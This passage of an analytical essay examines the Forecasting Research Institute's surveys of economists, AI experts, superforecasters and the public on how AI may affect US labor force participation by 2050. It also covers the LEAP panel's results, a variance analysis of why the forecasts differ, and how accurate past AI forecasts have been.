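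The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. FRI acknowledges that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as its politics or level of investment. An economist who imagines war or social unrest in the rapid scenario may forecast low participation for that reason.

The bigger problem is that the calculation uses the slow scenario as its baseline, as if AI had no effect on participation in that scenario. But the slow scenario includes AI that can do a good deal of office work in 2030, and it places no limit on progress over the following 20 years. The 4.2 points therefore measure the effect of AI arriving early, which could be much smaller than its whole effect.

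Official projections give some reason to suspect that the economists allowed for AI's effects even in the slow scenario. The Congressional Budget Office projects participation of about 62.2% in 2050, three points above the economists' forecast for that scenario. If the economists did allow for AI, the estimate of 10 million is too low. The fall to 55% would be about 19 million people if measured from the Budget Office's projection. But the economists may instead expect aging to reduce participation by more than the Budget Office does, in which case 19 million is too high.

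FRI used today's population, so the figure would be higher if the population grows by 2050. Reweighting also raised the figure, probably by a lot, because it widened the gap between the economists' unconditional and rapid forecasts for 2050 from 2.0 points to 3.3. The same calculation gives about 15 million for the AI experts, 12 million for the superforecasters and 5 million for the public.

### The same questions in a second panel

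FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers every month for three years, alongside superforecasters and the public. In February 2026 it gave the panel a shortened version of the questionnaire, which 231 experts answered, including 54 economists and 51 computer scientists. The computer scientists are the closest group in FRI's surveys to the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues polled.

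| LEAP group | Probability of rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, unconditional | Participation in 2050, rapid | Middle half of rapid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 47–60% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 59.3% | 50.0% | 30–57% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 59.0% | 52.0% | 44–60% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 50–60% |
| Public | 20% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 53–65% |

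*All figures are medians except in the last column.*

LEAP's economists and those in the main study both gave a median of 55% for the rapid 2050 case. This agreement makes the reweighted figure more credible, though both panels are small and FRI recruited them in similar ways.

The computer scientists thought the rapid scenario less likely than LEAP's economists did, but expected it to reduce employment more. A quarter of them forecast participation of 30% or lower, less than half of today's rate. Applying FRI's job-loss arithmetic to their medians gives about 25 million people, compared with 13 or 14 million for LEAP's economists. But their unconditional forecast is almost the same as everyone else's, so a survey that asked only for unconditional forecasts would not have shown the disagreement.

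LEAP's experts also thought rapid progress more likely than those in the main study did. The median economist gave it a 20% chance in LEAP and 10% in the main study, and the median AI expert gave it 23% in LEAP and 15% in the main study. The public's median was almost the same in both, at 20% in LEAP and 19% in the main study. LEAP collected its answers between February 9 and March 2, while many people in the main study had answered months earlier, so experts may have been changing their minds as AI improved. But the two surveys asked different people, and FRI can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of who was asked.

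## Why the forecasts differ, and whose have been accurate

People may disagree about AI's effect on jobs because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how it will affect the economy once it is capable. Test results for new models should bring their forecasts together if they disagree about AI's capabilities, but resolving a disagreement about the economy may take years of data on hiring and pay.

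### The case that the disagreement is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They run from 0.07 percentage points, by Daron Acemoglu, to about 30 points, in a model from the research group Epoch AI. That model's lead author doesn't expect such growth within ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) quotes Cunningham's explanation for gaps like this: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree less about AI's current effects, the speed of adoption, or how easily AI services can replace human ones.

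The estimates partly support this. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20% of US work tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who forecast growth of 18% a year, assume that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years. But if Acemoglu's estimate rose in proportion to the share of tasks automated, automating all of them would still add only about 15% to productivity over a decade, or 1.4% a year. The rest of the gap between the forecasts must come from other assumptions, such as how much money each automated task saves.

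Growth estimates are also a poor guide to jobs. Acemoglu expects little disruption to employment by 2030. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone stays employed while wages fall by about 85%, because they assume pay adjusts until everyone has work. Five of the 14 estimates don't cover employment at all.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, offers an economic explanation. Economists tend to think that "weak links", the steps in production that remain slow or scarce, will hold back everything else. Employers would still need people for any steps that machines couldn't do. But whether such steps remain depends partly on what AI can do, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces warnings of mass job losses to both a premise about AI, that it will soon be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions,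 and a premise about economics, that employers will adopt it rapidly.

### How FRI tested the claim

FRI tested Cunningham's claim on the four groups in its study. The researchers used each person's low, middle and high figures to estimate a probability for every outcome in the full range. They then pooled these estimates and measured the variance, which shows how widely the outcomes spread.

Some of the spread comes from not knowing which AI scenario will happen, which the researchers call variance between scenarios. The rest is variance within scenarios, which would remain even if everyone knew which scenario was coming. The researchers also divide each part into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people.

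They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

On average, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects 2.8%. If B accepted A's 40% chance of rapid progress, B's forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. In this example, 89% of the variance lies between scenarios. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario for only 3%. Cunningham would be right about these two forecasters.

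The real answers look very different. The table divides up the variance in forecasts of US labor force participation in 2050.

| Group | Own uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | All variance between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.7% |
| AI experts | 34.0% | 61.7% | 4.3% |
| Superforecasters | 71.8% | 25.4% | 2.7% |
| Public | 57.8% | 40.9% | 1.3% |

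*Rounding means that some rows do not add up to 100%.*

Economists' disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 0.2% of the total. Its standard deviation (a typical distance from the group's average) is about 0.3 percentage points of participation, compared with 4.2 points for their disagreement within scenarios.

The share is so small because economists expect the scenarios to have similar results. An economist certain of slow progress and one certain of rapid progress would differ by only about four points if both accepted the group's median forecasts for 2050.

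A simpler comparison supports FRI's conclusion. Economists who considered rapid progress more likely forecast slightly lower participation than their colleagues, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. The computer scientists in FRI's second panel, LEAP, also support it, because they thought rapid progress less likely but were more pessimistic about its effects.

### Problems with the test

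FRI concedes that respondents may have pictured the same scenario differently. Each covers both software and robotics, so one economist may have imagined excellent robots and another clumsy ones. If their job forecasts then differed, the calculation would count a disagreement about AI as one about the economy. The researchers think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics. They also accept that the study may have missed the most extreme views of AI, including those of people expecting far more than the rapid scenario describes.

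The study's design suggests two further objections, which FRI does not raise. One is that the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, even though economists disagreed widely about the chance of slow progress (the middle half of their answers ran from 17% to 60%). This matters because most of the disagreement arises in the merged scenario, which accounts for 32 of the economists' 39.7 percentage points and 52 of the AI experts' 61.7. Only a small part of the disagreement therefore concerns the effects of "highly capable AI systems", although the paper's abstract describes the disagreement that way.

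The other objection is that the scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to 2030. Two people with identical views of the economy could give different forecasts for 2050 because they expect different AI progress after 2030, and the calculation would count this as economic disagreement. Among economists, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. Among AI experts, it rises from 15.5% to 61.7%. These increases are consistent with the objection but don't establish it, because disagreement would probably grow over a longer period anyway.

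Respondents may also have struggled to imagine the rapid scenario. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can, and answers that "things would go bananas". The survey showed respondents charts of past values, which may have made the rapid scenario harder to imagine. FRI says respondents may have anchored on these charts, starting from the past figures and adjusting too little. Anchoring would make the forecasts for different scenarios more alike, and so reduce the share of disagreement that the calculation attributes to AI.

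FRI's result is therefore more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. It is also compatible with Cunningham's claim, because the published estimates assume AI that automates anywhere from one task in twenty to all tasks, while FRI's respondents all worked from the same three scenarios.

### The dispute over the scenario question

FRI first used the three scenarios in LEAP's opening survey in 2025, where it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the report on that survey, originally presented the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen.

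Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give the candidate a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%. The panelist expects 85% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The panelist should then answer 33%, the expected share of votes for the rapid scenario. But a panelist who misreads the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress will answer 20%, so the average answer is hard to interpret.

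Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that asking about a future vote lets FRI reward accurate answers, but FRI still changed the wording. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

In the later study of economists, FRI again asked about a future panel's judgment, and told respondents to allow for disagreement among its members. It also showed them an earlier panel's average answers, which were about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. The economists' own average for moderate progress was 47%, so some may have anchored on the earlier panel's 48%, though their average for rapid progress was 14%, well below the panel's 22%. This way of asking makes the 14% less certain, but it doesn't affect the forecasts of what would happen to jobs in each scenario.

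Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too advanced to be the lowest option. Murphy answered that people who expected even less progress could still choose it as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the level it described.

### AI's progress since the surveys

In programming, AI has now passed the slow scenario's threshold of handling about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the best public models complete half of the tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That task length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

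The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all jobs that take up to five days (about 40 working hours). If models keep improving at the rate METR measured, they will complete half of 40-hour tasks by early 2027, but almost all of them will take longer. METR's tasks also have answers that can be checked, while freelance clients often want things that are harder to specify.

By spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters had begun to raise their estimates of AI's importance. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040. The answers use a ten-point scale on which 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'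 from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every occupation that is not primarily physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. These dates are surprisingly late, given that only two months earlier the panel's median expert had given the rapid scenario a 20% chance by 2030. The definition is stricter than the rapid scenario's, but the difference may also be another effect of wording.

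A new model almost reached one of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey had even closed. METR also measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

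### Whose forecasts have been accurate

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and their record on AI is much weaker. In 2022 FRI ran a forecasting tournament that included questions about AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability). According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and AI experts gave 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress, but four related questions are a small test of their accuracy.

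The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed it by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

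Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but it was 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Forecasters have sometimes been close, but their larger misses have mostly been underestimates.

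These scores are all for forecasts of AI's abilities or AI companies' revenue, not jobs. They are a reason to trust AI experts and company leaders over superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but not to trust Dario Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment, which also depends on how employers and workers respond.

AI revenue is more closely related to employment than benchmark scores are, because it shows that customers find AI worth paying for. The essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* contrasts AI's revenue growth with the modest economic forecasts in FRI's study, and argues that the burden of proof is on people who expect very slow change. But companies can buy AI to help their staff as well as to replace them, so revenue could rise with or without job losses.

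### The job market so far

Faster progress in AI has not yet produced a large change in the main US employment statistics.

| US measure | Start of 2025 | 2026 | Economists' forecast for 2030 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 4.2% | 5% | 6% |

*The 2026 participation rate is for February. The unemployment rate is the starting point for the forecasts in Indeed Hiring Lab's July survey.*

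Labor force participation fell by 0.6 percentage points in 13 months, more than a third of the decline economists expected over five years. But an aging population was already pulling the rate down, and 13 months is too short a period to show a trend. The small rise in unemployment is also well within its normal fluctuations.

AI's effects may appear first among young workers. A study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, cited by FRI, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something other than AI may have caused it.

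Economists may soon have a track record too, because FRI also asked for forecasts of US unemployment in March 2026 and of growth in GDP and productivity over the year. The researchers can already score the unemployment forecasts, but accuracy over a few months would be weak evidence of who is right about 2050.
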